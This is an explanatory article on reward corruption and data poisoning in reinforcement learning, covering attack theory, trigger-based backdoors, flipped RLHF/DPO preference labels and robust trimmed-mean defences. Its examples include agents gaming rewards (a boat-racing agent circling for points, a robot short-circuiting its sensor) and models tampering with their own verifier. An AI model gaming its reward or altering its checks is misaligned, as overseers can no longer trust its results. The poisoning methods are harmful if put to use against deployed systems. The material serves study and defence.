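# Reward corruption and data poisoning in reinforcement learning, and how learners can correct for them

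## How a learning agent's data become corrupted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number that measures how well the action turned out, and over many rounds it comes to favor actions that earn high numbers. Companies use reinforcement learning to choose which advertisement to show on a web page, engineers use it to control robots, and AI developers use it to improve the reasoning of large language models. Because the designer tells the agent only how well it has done, not what to do, the agent learns the wrong behavior if a faulty sensor, an unreliable grader or an attacker changes the numbers.

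The *true reward* is the value the designer intends, and the *observed reward* is the value the learner receives. *Reward corruption* is any process, accidental or deliberate, that makes the two differ. *Data poisoning* is the deliberate alteration of training data to change how the learner behaves. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) argued that software bugs, sensor faults and hijacked reward signals all pose the same problem of how to optimise the true reward when the reward data may be corrupt.

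### States, actions and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) explains the standard vocabulary in detail. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. The record of one step, (s, a, r, s′), is a *transition*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state, and the agent tries to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually gives later rewards less weight.

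The simplest case has a single state that never changes. This is the *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, which were once nicknamed one-armed bandits. The agent chooses among several actions, called arms, each with an unknown mean reward, and has to find the best one while it plays. Much of the theory of corruption starts with bandits because the learner only has to estimate each arm's mean reward.

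With more than one state the learner must also look ahead. Q-learning does this by keeping a table of estimates Q(s, a), each standing for the total future reward that follows from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. After every transition it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here η is a small step size, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state. The bracketed term is the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate. Bad data can enter this term through both r and s′.

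Policy-gradient methods do without the table and adjust the parameters θ of the policy π directly:

θ ← θ + η (r − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

The gradient term points in the direction that increases the probability of action a, and b is a baseline, typically an average of recent rewards. The update makes an action more likely when its reward is above the baseline and less likely when it is below. In tasks with many steps, the sum of the rewards that follow the action replaces r.

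An online learner collects its own data while it learns. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines an offline learner as one that uses previously collected data and gathers no more. Offline learning is easily confused with "off-policy" learning, which uses data that some other policy produced but often involves collecting more data online, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out. Offline learning suits medicine and driving, where letting a half-trained agent experiment could kill people.

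When false rewards make a good action look bad, an online learner stops trying it and so stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake. An offline learner cannot repeat a suspicious step to check it.

### Where the errors get in

A reward passes through several stages before it changes the agent's behaviour, usually starting with a sensor. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, note that temperature and lighting affect a robot's sensors, which makes its reported rewards noisy. Everitt and colleagues imagine a worse case, in which a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The sensor's reading then travels to the learner through a channel, which an outsider can hijack. In principle, a sufficiently capable agent can hijack it too, and could then give itself any reward.

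Rewards often come from people. Different instructors may give very different feedback on the same behaviour, and an agent may deceive or influence its supervisor. Some people supply rewards without knowing it. For example, an advertising platform treats every click as a reward. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, describe how click fraud exploits this. A bot keeps making searches that bring up a certain advertisement but never clicks on it, so the platform's algorithm rates the advertisement as unpopular and shows a competitor's instead. Fake reviews do similar harm to a system that recommends restaurants, as does building work next door to a good restaurant, although nobody intends it.

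A *verifier* commonly grades a language model's answers. It is a program or model that marks each answer right or wrong, for instance by comparing it with an answer key or by running generated code against tests. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) identify four sources of error: the answer key may be wrong or incomplete, the software may fail to extract the answer properly, the checker itself may be faulty, and the model in training may have enough access to alter its own verifier. Even a simple checker that matches strings of text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. One audit in the survey tested four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers on rewritten but mathematically identical answers. The strictest accepted 53.8% of the answers and the most lenient 95.2%.

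Stored data can be corrupted at any time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who can replace whole transitions in a dataset, not just their rewards. Suppose a driving log shows a car arriving safely on the far side of a junction when it had to brake halfway. Even if every reward in the log is correct, the Q-learning update will use the value of a state that the action does not lead to, and the manoeuvre will seem better than it is.

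### Three models of corruption

Researchers describe these accidents and attacks with three mathematical models. Whether a reward is wrong depends on chance in the first model, on the agent's state in the second, and on an opponent in the third.

A *noise channel* leaves it to chance. A fixed random process turns each true reward into an observed one, and if rewards take only finitely many values, a table describes the process completely. This is the *confusion matrix* M, whose entry in row j and column k is the probability that the learner observes value k when the true value is j. When the only rewards are 0 and 1, two numbers determine the whole table. The *false-positive rate* ρ0 is the chance that a bad outcome earns a reward, and the *false-negative rate* ρ1 is the chance that a good outcome earns none. The average observed reward for a given true reward is then

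E[observed | true] = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) × true

The factor in brackets is the *signal factor* J = 1 − ρ0 − ρ1, the share of the true difference between good and bad outcomes that remains in the observed reward. J is 1 when there are no errors and 0 when the observed reward carries no information about the true one. When J is negative, bad outcomes earn more than good ones. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based checker, which gives a J of about 0.90. A language model grading the same problems produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, for a J of about 0.50.

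In the simplest version of the model, which Wang and colleagues adopt, the error rates are the same in every state, and a learner that knows M can invert it to correct for the noise on average. Policy-gradient training already tolerates this kind of noise to some extent, because the baseline b absorbs the constant ρ0 and J only shrinks what is left. As long as J is positive, the updates still point in the right direction on average.

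Errors *fixed to certain states* need not involve chance. Everitt and colleagues model them with a corrupt reward Markov decision process, in which each state has a function that turns the true reward into the observed one. The shower gives the robot the maximum reward on every visit, whatever the true reward is. In practice, an agent trained on a boat-racing game found that it could score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. Verifiers can have such errors too. The survey by Gupta and Joshi mentions a mathematics checker that accepts any answer off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or larger. Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because it returns the same wrong value each time. An agent can also learn to seek out states where the observed reward is too high, which it cannot do with random errors.

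The third model assumes an adversary who chooses what to alter, within a budget. One way to set the budget is the *corruption rate* ε, the share of samples or episodes that the adversary has altered. In the version of Zhang and colleagues the attacker inspects all N transitions in a dataset and replaces up to εN of them with anything whatever, including rewards of any size. The alternative is the *corruption level* C, which adds up the sizes of the alterations over training. For bandits Lykouris and colleagues define it by taking, in each round t, the largest change to the reward of any action a:

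C = Σ_t max_a | observed reward_t(a) − true reward_t(a) |

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye et al., 2023) extends this second kind of budget to stored data. The attacker may alter every record, as long as the total corruption stays within the limit.

Two attacks can have the same C but very different values of ε. In a dataset of 10,000 rewards between 0 and 1, an attacker who changes 100 of them from 1 to 0 produces an ε of 0.01 and a C of 100. An attacker who shifts every reward by 0.01 also produces a C of 100, but an ε of 1. Deleting the corrupted records might protect a learner from the first attack, but after the second it would leave no data to learn from.

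What the attacker can see also matters. An *oblivious* adversary chooses all its alterations in advance, without watching the learner. A *weak* adversary sees the learner's past actions but must decide how much to alter before seeing the current one. An *adaptive* adversary sees the current action before deciding. These terms vary between papers. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, call an adversary that sees the current action "strong". Lykouris and colleagues use "adaptive" for an adversary that knows how likely each action is but not which one the learner will draw, which is a weak adversary as defined here. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) also uses "adaptive" in this looser sense.

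Liu and colleagues also show that the difference in what the adversary sees is equivalent to a difference in how corruption is counted. Guarantees against the weak adversary count the largest alteration planned for any action in each round, whereas guarantees against the adaptive one count only the alteration for the action the learner took. An adaptive adversary can therefore reserve a large alteration for one action and have it count only when the learner picks that action. A weak adversary gains much the same power if the learner follows a deterministic rule, because it can predict the next action, so the distinction matters only when the learner randomises its choices.

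### Bias, variance and regret

An estimate can be wrong because it is scattered or because it is off-centre. *Variance* measures the scatter, how much the estimate would move from one sample of data to the next. *Bias* is the distance between the average of those estimates and the truth. If each reading of a reward carries a constant error β plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average of n independent readings has an expected squared error of

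β² + σ²/n

More data drives the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first, which is why zero-mean noise averages out. If a sensor is sometimes 0.3 too high and equally often 0.3 too low, the learner only takes longer to learn. A sensor that always reads 0.1 too high makes the learner increasingly confident in an estimate that is 0.1 too high. As Everitt and colleagues observe, most reinforcement-learning methods allow for noise in the reward. Corruption is harder to handle because the observed reward may no longer be an unbiased estimate of the true one.

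Random flips of a binary reward do not average out, even when successes and failures are misreported at the same rate. If a sensor misreports 10% of each, successes average 0.9 instead of 1 and failures average 0.1 instead of 0, because an error can only lower the reward for a success and raise the reward for a failure.

Some biases are harmless. If every action in a bandit gains the same bonus, the learner still picks the best one because their order doesn't change. A bias causes problems when it favours some actions or states over others. With many states, the error also spreads, because Q-learning passes an inflated value back to every state from which the agent can reach the faulty one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a robot that expects an observed reward of 1 at every step in the shower will value the shower at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, even if the true reward there is zero.

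Researchers usually measure the resulting harm by *regret*, the true reward lost compared with the best policy. Everitt and colleagues do this, while Lykouris and colleagues compare totals of the observed, possibly corrupted rewards. For the latter's bandits, the two versions differ by at most 2C, because corruption can shift the learner's total and the best action's total by at most C each. This difference is small when C is small, but with heavy corruption a learner could look faultless on observed rewards while losing true reward in every round.

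### Two actions with faulty sensors

For example, in a small bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions A and B. Each try either succeeds, with true reward 1, or fails, with true reward 0. A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%, so A is the better choice. Each action has its own sensor, and B's sometimes reports success after a failure.

| Action | True success rate | ρ0 | ρ1 | J | Observed success rate |
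|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 58% |
| B | 50% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 65% |

The noise channel formula gives the values in the last column, which are 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58 for A and 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 for B. A's true lead is 10 points, but B leads by 7 points in the observed data, so a learner that does not correct for the noise picks B.

More data makes the learner more likely to prefer B, the worse action. After 100 tries of each action, random variation still affects the comparison, and the learner prefers B with a probability of roughly 85%. After 1,000 tries of each, the probability exceeds 99.9%. Each further choice of B yields an average of 0.1 fewer successes than the better action, so 1,000 more rounds add a regret of about 100 successes, even though B looks like the right choice throughout, judging by the observed rewards.

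The reversal happens because the error rates depend on the action. False positives alone would not cause it. If A had the same bad sensor as B, its observed rate would be 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%, still ahead of B's 65%. The lead would be half as large, and the learner would need about four times as many tries to detect it, but would eventually settle on the right action.

A learner can respond to corrupted data in two broad ways. *Filtering* means deleting or trimming data judged to be corrupted, before or during estimation, and trusting the rest. *Correction* means keeping the data and adjusting the estimate to account for the corruption. A learner can filter only if it can tell, at least roughly, which records are bad, whereas correction requires some account of how records go bad. If a sensor with a scale from 0 to 1 occasionally reads 1,000, filtering is the natural remedy, because the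 false readings are plainly out of range. False records of A and B can't be identified this way, because every record is a 0 or a 1 and a false success for B looks exactly like a real one. A learner that knew the four error rates could still calculate the true success rates from the observed ones and choose A, without learning which of its records were wrong.

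## What poisoning attacks can achieve

In the example of actions A and B, a faulty sensor misled the learner by accident. An attacker can get the same result with far fewer false records by choosing which ones to alter. Suppose both sensors work and a dataset holds 1,000 tries of each action, with 600 successes for A and 500 for B. An attacker who turns 101 of A's successes into failures puts B ahead by 500 to 499 by changing about 5% of the 2,000 records. Randomly flipping 5% of the records would, on average, only narrow A's lead from 10 percentage points to 9.

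Some attackers want the learner to adopt a particular policy, while others will accept any bad one. Backdoor attackers want a policy that performs well until a signal they chose appears. How much an attacker has to alter depends on whether the learner gathers its own data, on what the attacker can see and change, and sometimes on the structure of the problem.

### Forcing a chosen policy

The early theory concerned *tabular* problems, whose states and actions are few enough to list. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019) studied the poisoning of stored data in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*. An attacker who wants the learner to adopt a target policy has to find false rewards under which that policy beats every other, preferably while staying close to the true rewards. Checking every alternative is impractical even in a small problem, because 10 states with 4 actions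 each allow about a million policies. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that it is enough to compare the target with the policies that differ from it in a single state, which reduces the number of comparisons in this example to 30. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) use this result in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*.

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) and *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) examined attacks on learners that collect their own data. According to *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024), both papers showed that slight interference with training can be enough to produce a poor policy. Many of these early attacks were *white-box*, meaning that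 the attacker knew the environment or the learning algorithm in detail. The 2021 work by Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues examined attacks where both the learner and the environment were unknown to the attacker.

An attacker has an advantage when the learner learns online rather than from stored data. To steer the learner from action A to action B, the attacker only has to lower A's rewards in the rounds when the learner tries A. As the learner tries A less often, the attacker has fewer rewards to alter.

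### Which problems can be poisoned cheaply

This advantage does not exist in every problem. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies when it exists in *linear* decision processes. In such a process, each state-action pair has a feature vector φ(s, a) of d numbers. The reward at step h of an episode is the weighted sum φ(s, a) · θ_h, and the transition probabilities are linear in the same features. Tabular problems are a special case in which every pair has a feature of its own.

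A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. A process is *attackable* for a target policy π† if an adaptive attacker can make any such learner follow π† in all but a vanishing share of T episodes, while the sum of all the attacker's changes to the learner's rewards grows more slowly than T.

To test for this, one looks for false reward weights θ† that give the target action the largest possible lead ε over its rivals:

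maximise ε, subject to

Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every other action a

φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†_h = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ_h

‖θ†_h‖ ≤ √d

These conditions must hold at every step h and in every state s that the target policy reaches. Q† is the total future reward under the false weights. The process is attackable if and only if the largest achievable lead, ε*, is positive.

An attack needs little corruption when some set of false rewards makes the target action strictly best in every state the target policy visits, while the rewards for the target action stay true. The attacker then changes rewards only when the learner deviates from the target policy, which a no-regret learner does less and less often. The limit on the size of θ† keeps the false rewards within bounds. A standard solver can compute ε* when there are finitely many states and actions.

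For example, suppose a farm robot chooses between a half dose and a full dose of fertiliser, with true rewards of 0.3 and 0.6, and an attacker wants it to stick to the half dose. Each episode lasts one step, so Q† is the false reward. If the learner estimates the two rewards separately, the attacker can leave the half dose at 0.3 and report 0 for every full dose. The half dose then leads by 0.3, so ε* is at least 0.3 and the attack requires only a small total change to the rewards. If the learner tries the full dose 200 times in 100,000 rounds, the attacker changes the rewards by a total of 200 × 0.6 = 120.

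Now suppose the learner assumes that the reward is proportional to the dose, θ × dose, where the true θ is 0.6. If the half-dose reward stays at 0.3, θ† must also be 0.6, so the full dose keeps its reward of 0.6 and ε* = 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. False zeros for the full dose have only a temporary effect, because every unaltered half-dose reward moves the estimate of θ back up. The half dose looks better only if θ is negative, so the attacker must also lower the half-dose rewards, by more than 0.3 in each round. Over 100,000 rounds, these changes total more than 30,000. The true rewards are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the learner represents them.

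The condition also accounts for some older results. Zhang, Ma and colleagues had limited each change to a reward to a maximum size Δ, and had found a critical value Δc for tabular problems. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues recover it from their own test, with the limit on θ† replaced by the limit on each change:

ε* = 2(Δ − Δc) / (1 + γ)

This is positive exactly when Δ exceeds Δc. In 2022, Rangi and colleagues constructed a two-step problem in which no attacker could enforce the target, and its ε* is −0.1.

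A process counts as attackable only if an attack can succeed against every no-regret learner, so it is "resistant" if the attack fails against even one. The proof for negative ε* uses one standard algorithm, LSVI-UCB, and another learner on the same problem might still be easy to poison. The result also concerns one target policy at a time. An attacker who fails to enforce a policy exactly may succeed with a similar one, and the theorem does not rule out other kinds of damage.

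Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the condition on three simulated control tasks: a car climbing a hill, a running robot and a pendulum. These tasks are not linear, so they first trained a program to find features that make them approximately linear. Because training involves chance, the same task came out vulnerable in some runs and resistant in others. They collected 100 cases of each kind and attacked each for up to 20,000 episodes. In the cases predicted to be vulnerable, the learner adopted the target behaviour 97% to 100% of the time, depending on the task. In those predicted to be resistant, the attack failed 88% to 93% of the time. The condition is therefore a good predictor but not a guarantee, particularly for the original nonlinear task.

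An attacker who doesn't know the environment has to learn about it first, which raises the total cost of the attack. This cost has a proven upper bound that grows as T^(3/4), where T is the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. Ignoring the logarithmic factors, the bound on the cost per episode falls by a factor of ten when T rises from 10,000 to 100 million, because T^(3/4) rises only from 1,000 to 1 million. The bound assumes that the learner belongs to a particular family and that the early phase of the attack succeeds. If that phase fails, a different attack might still work.

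### Stored data and unknown learners

An attacker who poisons a stored dataset cannot influence what data the learner collects next. A medical record still shows what a good doctor did, even if someone attaches a false reward to it. Most recent offline algorithms are also *pessimistic*, meaning they avoid actions the dataset does not cover. This limits the damage false rewards can do.

Xu and colleagues built an attack on offline learners that requires access to the whole dataset but no knowledge of the learning algorithm and no view of the training. It aims to make the learner choose any low-performing policy by changing rewards so that good policies supported by the data look bad and bad ones look good. They capped both the largest single change and the total change, setting the total to the amount needed to reverse the sign of 30% of the rewards at random.

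The experiments covered six combinations of dataset and algorithm, using data from D4RL, a standard collection of simulated robot data. The six scores added up to 488 on clean data, 414 after random reversal and 331 after the new attack. In one walking task, the new attack cut the score from 80.2 to 31.9, while random reversal cut it only to 78.7. Other attacks did more harm on some datasets. On one running dataset, an older attack adapted from online learning cut the score from 44.3 to 1.7, while the new attack cut it only to 37.8. On a hopping dataset, random reversal did slightly more harm than the new attack.

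On a dataset recorded by a single, moderately good walking policy, the learner scored 81.8 with clean rewards. It still scored 67.7 with every reward reversed, because the dataset contained little bad behaviour for it to copy.

Attackers can also falsify the transitions and leave the rewards alone. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, attack agents that plan with a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what each action will lead to. Developers often fine-tune such a model on data from a robot in use. The attacker replaces the recorded next state in a limited share of these data, so that plans that look good in the simulator go badly in reality. Each change is close in size to the model's ordinary prediction errors, but small errors compound over a long plan.

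Hu and colleagues caused large drops in return on several sets of simulated control tasks by poisoning a small fraction of the data. Their main experiments are a worst case, because the attacker knew the model's structure and starting weights and had a clean copy of the environment. Checks on individual records, a detector that adds up deviations along a trajectory, and a training method that trims badly fitting data all failed to stop the attack. These defences were not adapted to the attack, so the result does not show that filtering in general would fail, but it casts doubt on any filter that relies on poisoned records standing out.

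### Backdoors that act on a trigger

A backdoor makes an agent take the attacker's target action whenever it observes a *trigger*, such as a small checkerboard pattern in a camera image. The agent must otherwise perform as well as one trained without poisoning, or its developers will notice. Early attacks of this kind, TrojDRL and BadRL, inserted the trigger into some of the training observations, then gave the agent a fixed reward of +c for the target action and −c for any other.

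Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved in *SleeperNets* that attacks using fixed rewards cannot always work, however large c is. In their first counterexample, the agent can take the target action at once, which earns c and ends the episode, or take another action, which gives a reward of −c but keeps the agent alive. If the trigger stays in view, the surviving agent can earn c at every later step by taking the target action. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, these later rewards make survival worth nearly 100c, compared with c for taking the target action immediately. Raising c scales both values equally, so it doesn't help the attacker.

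A second counterexample shows how fixed poisoned rewards can spoil normal behaviour. An agent can take a fast or a slow route to a finish with reward c, and the slow route passes through one extra state. The trigger appears in that state with probability β, and the agent then receives another c. The delay reduces the value of the finishing reward by a fraction 1 − γ, so the slow route is better whenever β is greater than 1 − γ. If the attacker poisons 0.5% of observations, the slow route is better for any γ above 0.995.

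SleeperNets removes both problems by varying the false reward. In triggered states, this reward cancels the value of whatever comes next, so only whether the agent takes the target action matters. The attacker also adjusts the preceding reward to compensate, which leaves the values of ordinary states unchanged. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy in the altered problem always takes the target action when the trigger is present and is otherwise optimal in the original problem. The proof assumes that triggers never occur naturally and that the attacker knows the value of every state. In practice, the attacker estimates these values from completed episodes, and so needs to read and change observations and rewards on the training machine.

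In six simulated environments, including highway driving, bitcoin trading and Atari games, the agents took the target action 100% of the time when shown the trigger. Without it, they performed at least 96.5% as well as an unpoisoned agent. The attacker could poison at most 0.005% to 0.5% of observations, depending on the environment. In the highway task, versions of TrojDRL and BadRL that could not alter the agent's actions succeeded 57.2% and 0.2% of the time. Their fixed reward changes often worked well in other environments, and both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on the game Breakout.

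These figures are averages over three training runs at the best of several settings. In a car-racing task, SleeperNets succeeded less than a quarter of the time without the term that cancels future value. It succeeded 100% of the time when that term was at full strength and the attack used the larger reward. The term is the attack's weak point, because it can make the false rewards very large, and a developer who scans for outliers might find them.

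### Flipped and invented preferences

Language models often learn from comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer collects thousands of these labels. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to the labels and then trains the language model to score well on it. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the developer trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. Attackers can flip existing labels or add their own comparisons.

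Experiments on such attacks came before the theory. Rando and Tramèr proposed backdoors for models trained on human feedback in 2023, and Baumgärtner and colleagues investigated injected comparisons in 2024. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, then asked how many labels an attacker has to flip to make DPO produce a chosen policy. They assume a *log-linear* policy, in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant for each prompt. Flipping one label then shifts the gradient, the direction in which training pushes the weights, by

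± β × (features of one answer − features of the other)

Here β is a DPO hyperparameter, and the sign depends on the original label. The shift stays the same throughout training, so the attacker can add up the effects of many flips in advance. Since each feature vector has length at most 1, a single flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β.

Let g† be the gradient that the honest data would produce if training had already reached the target policy. It measures how hard they pull the model away from the target, and the flips have to cancel it. The attacker therefore needs

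number of flips ≥ ‖g†‖ / (2β)

If β is 0.1 and g† has length 200, the attacker must flip at least 1,000 labels, or 10% of a dataset of 10,000. The gradient from the honest data usually grows with the number of comparisons, since each one adds to it, so a larger dataset tends to require more flips.

The attacker may be unable to produce the target with any number of flips, because they can only flip pairs already in the dataset. If the two answers in every pair differ only in length, no set of flips can teach the model to be rude. Deciding whether a suitable set of flips exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. On Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, the search for small sets of flips worked considerably better when the pairs pushed the gradient in more distinct directions. For policies that are not log-linear, including ordinary neural networks,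 the effect of a flip generally changes during training, and the simple sum no longer holds.

Adding comparisons gives the attacker more freedom. Nika and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the environment fully and can write a pair of answers with any desired difference in features. For DPO with log-linear policies, they derive a minimum number of added pairs, which is approximately

λ(D − √τ)² / 0.28 − n

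D is the distance between the target policy's weights and those of the reference model from which training starts. λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model, τ is the error the attacker will tolerate, and n is the number of existing pairs. With λ = 1, D = 20 and negligible τ, the first term is about 1,400, so the attacker must add at least 400 pairs to a dataset of 1,000. For a dataset of 10,000, the formula gives a negative number, so it provides no useful minimum for the number of pairs the attacker must add.

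Yang and colleagues describe this work as showing that the attacker must add a number of pairs proportional to the size of the original dataset. However, the proportional growth appears in the upper bounds, which give a number of pairs that is sufficient. A better attack might need fewer, so these bounds don't establish that a large dataset protects a model. Nika and colleagues also compare DPO with RLHF and find that DPO becomes relatively harder to poison as the target moves further from the reference model.

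### Costs, access and evidence from real systems

The costs below are in different units, so they show what each attacker must be able to do rather than which attack is cheapest.

| Attack | Goal | Access | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online rewards, known environment (Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues) | Chosen policy | Sees and alters every reward | Grows more slowly than T if ε* > 0 | Target behaviour in 97–100% of cases predicted vulnerable |
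| Online rewards, unknown environment (Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues) | Chosen policy | Sees and alters every reward | At most about T^(3/4), under conditions | Target policy in all but about T^(3/4) episodes (theory) |
| Stored rewards (Xu and colleagues) | Any bad policy | Whole dataset, not the algorithm | Equal to reversing 30% of rewards | Total score down from 488 to 331 |
| Stored transitions (Hu and colleagues) | Low return | Fine-tuning data and, in the main tests, model weights | Small share of next states | Large drops in simulated control |
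| Backdoor (Rathbun and colleagues) | Chosen action on a trigger | Observations and rewards during training | 0.005–0.5% of observations | 100% trigger success in six environments |
| Flipped preferences (Yang and colleagues) | Chosen policy | Existing labels | At least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips | Possible only if the existing pairs allow it |
| Added preferences (Nika and colleagues) | Chosen policy | Can add any comparison | Sufficient number grows in proportion to n | Policy close to the target (theory) |

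The backdoor attack alters very little, but it requires extensive access. An attacker who can rewrite observations and rewards on the training machine has already broken into it, so Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolating training systems. Xu and colleagues consider a dishonest company that supplies a developer's data and would therefore hold the complete dataset without any break-in. Hu and colleagues see a compromised logging system or an insider as the likely routes.

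These papers offer little evidence about attacks on deployed systems. Their experiments used simulators and public datasets to show what an attacker could do, not how often attacks happen. The click fraud that Lykouris and colleagues describe is closer to everyday practice, because a bot can feed false rewards to an advertising platform just by using it. People who supply preference labels can also submit false ones without breaking into anything. But a single labeller sees only a small part of the data, whereas the attackers in the theory can choose freely among all the labels.

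## The case for removing or trimming outliers

An attacker who controls one sensor, one labeller or one user account can alter only a small share of the data, but can put anything into that share. Filtering suits this situation because it assumes only that corruption is rare, so the designer doesn't have to know a sensor's error rates or guess what the attacker wants. If 99% of the rewards are genuine, the other 1% should have little effect on the estimate, whatever their values.

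Methods for removing or trimming outliers come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are wrong. They limit the damage that a small share of false values can do, however large those values are. They offer little protection against false values that look ordinary, such as a wrong 0 from a binary sensor or the small changes to next states that Hu and colleagues used against world models.

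### Averages that resist extreme values

The statistician Peter Huber proposed the standard model of rare corruption. Each observation comes from the true distribution P with probability 1 − ε, and from some other distribution Z with probability ε:

observed reward ~ (1 − ε) P + ε Z

In *Huber contamination*, the false observations are selected at random, and the attacker can give them any values. In *strong contamination*, the attacker also chooses which observations make up the falsified share ε.

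The ordinary mean fails in both cases. If genuine rewards average 5 and an attacker replaces 1% of them with 1,000, the mean rises to 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 14.95. If the attacker uses 1,000,000 instead, it rises to about 10,005.

The median is much harder to move than the mean. As long as more than half of the values are genuine, it lies between the smallest and largest genuine values. Maity and Mitra (2026) point out in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* that if an action's true reward is always the same number, the median is then exactly that number. But reinforcement learning aims for the highest mean reward, and the median can be far from the mean when rewards are skewed. An action that gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise has a mean of 1 and a median of 0, so a learner that relied on medians would prefer an action that always gives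 0.5.

A *trimmed mean* is a compromise between the two. Gábor Lugosi and Shahar Mendelson published the following version in 2021:

1. Split the n observed values into two equal halves.
2. Sort the first half and find the two cut-offs that separate its lowest and highest share ζ from the rest. This share is 8ε plus an allowance for chance, which shrinks as n grows.
3. In the second half, raise every value below the lower cut-off to that cut-off, and lower every value above the upper cut-off in the same way.
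4. Average the second half.

This works because an attacker has limited influence over the cut-offs. Suppose the genuine values have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and ignore sampling error. An attacker who alters εn values could at worst place them all in the first half, where they make up a share of 2ε. A share of 8ε of that half lies above the upper cut-off, and at most 2ε can be false, so at least 6ε is genuine. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/k² of the genuine values can lie more than k standard deviations from μ. A cut-off with 6ε of genuine values above it can therefore be no higher than μ + σ/√(6ε), whatever values the attacker chooses. The same argument limits the lower cut-off.

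After step 3, no false value in the second half is further than σ/√(6ε) from μ. Since false values make up at most 2ε of that half, they contribute an error of at most

2ε × σ/√(6ε) ≈ 0.8 σ√ε

Trimming the genuine values adds an error of its own. This is also proportional to σ√ε, because values rare enough to fall outside the cut-offs can't add much to the mean if the variance is finite. With sampling error included, the full result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

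| estimate − μ | ≤ c σ ( √ε + √(log(4/δ)/n) )

where c is a constant. The first term acts as a bias, so more data does not shrink it.

Suppose there are 100,000 rewards from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker replaces 1% of them with 1,000, spread evenly over the two halves. The cut-offs are then about 3.6 and 6.5, and the trimmed mean is about 5.02. It stays at 5.02 if each corrupted reward is a million instead. The formal guarantee is much looser, since the published value of c, about 35, allows an error of up to 3.7 where the actual error is 0.02. The bound is more useful for showing how the error grows with ε than for predicting its size. The method also requires ε to be below 1/16, because the two cut-offs meet when ζ reaches one half.

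### Deleting samples or limiting their influence

Despite its name, this trimmed mean moves extreme values to a cut-off instead of deleting them. In the example, it lowers both a false 1,000 and a genuine 7 to about 6.5, without having to decide whether either is bad. Deletion requires that decision for each sample. Deleting a false value works better than lowering it to the cut-off, where it still raises the average a little. But deleting a genuine 7 by mistake does more harm than lowering it to 6.5, which still counts as a high reward.

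Trimming requires values that can be sorted from low to high, such as the rewards for a single action. The samples that train a policy with many parameters have no such order. Each sample shifts the parameters in its own direction, and a shift that is modest for each parameter may be extreme for some combination of them. When training such policies, researchers usually look for suspicious samples and delete them, though some methods give each sample a weight that depends on how uncertain the learner is about it.

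### Filtered Policy Gradient

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extended outlier deletion to policy-gradient learning. The paper assumes an adaptive adversary that knows both the environment and the learning algorithm. At every step, the adversary sees the state, the action, the true reward and the true next state, and can then replace the reward and next state with any values. Its only limit is that it can interfere in at most a fraction ε of the episodes. A malicious chatbot user has roughly this kind of power, since they fully control what they say in their own conversations but can't alter anyone else's.

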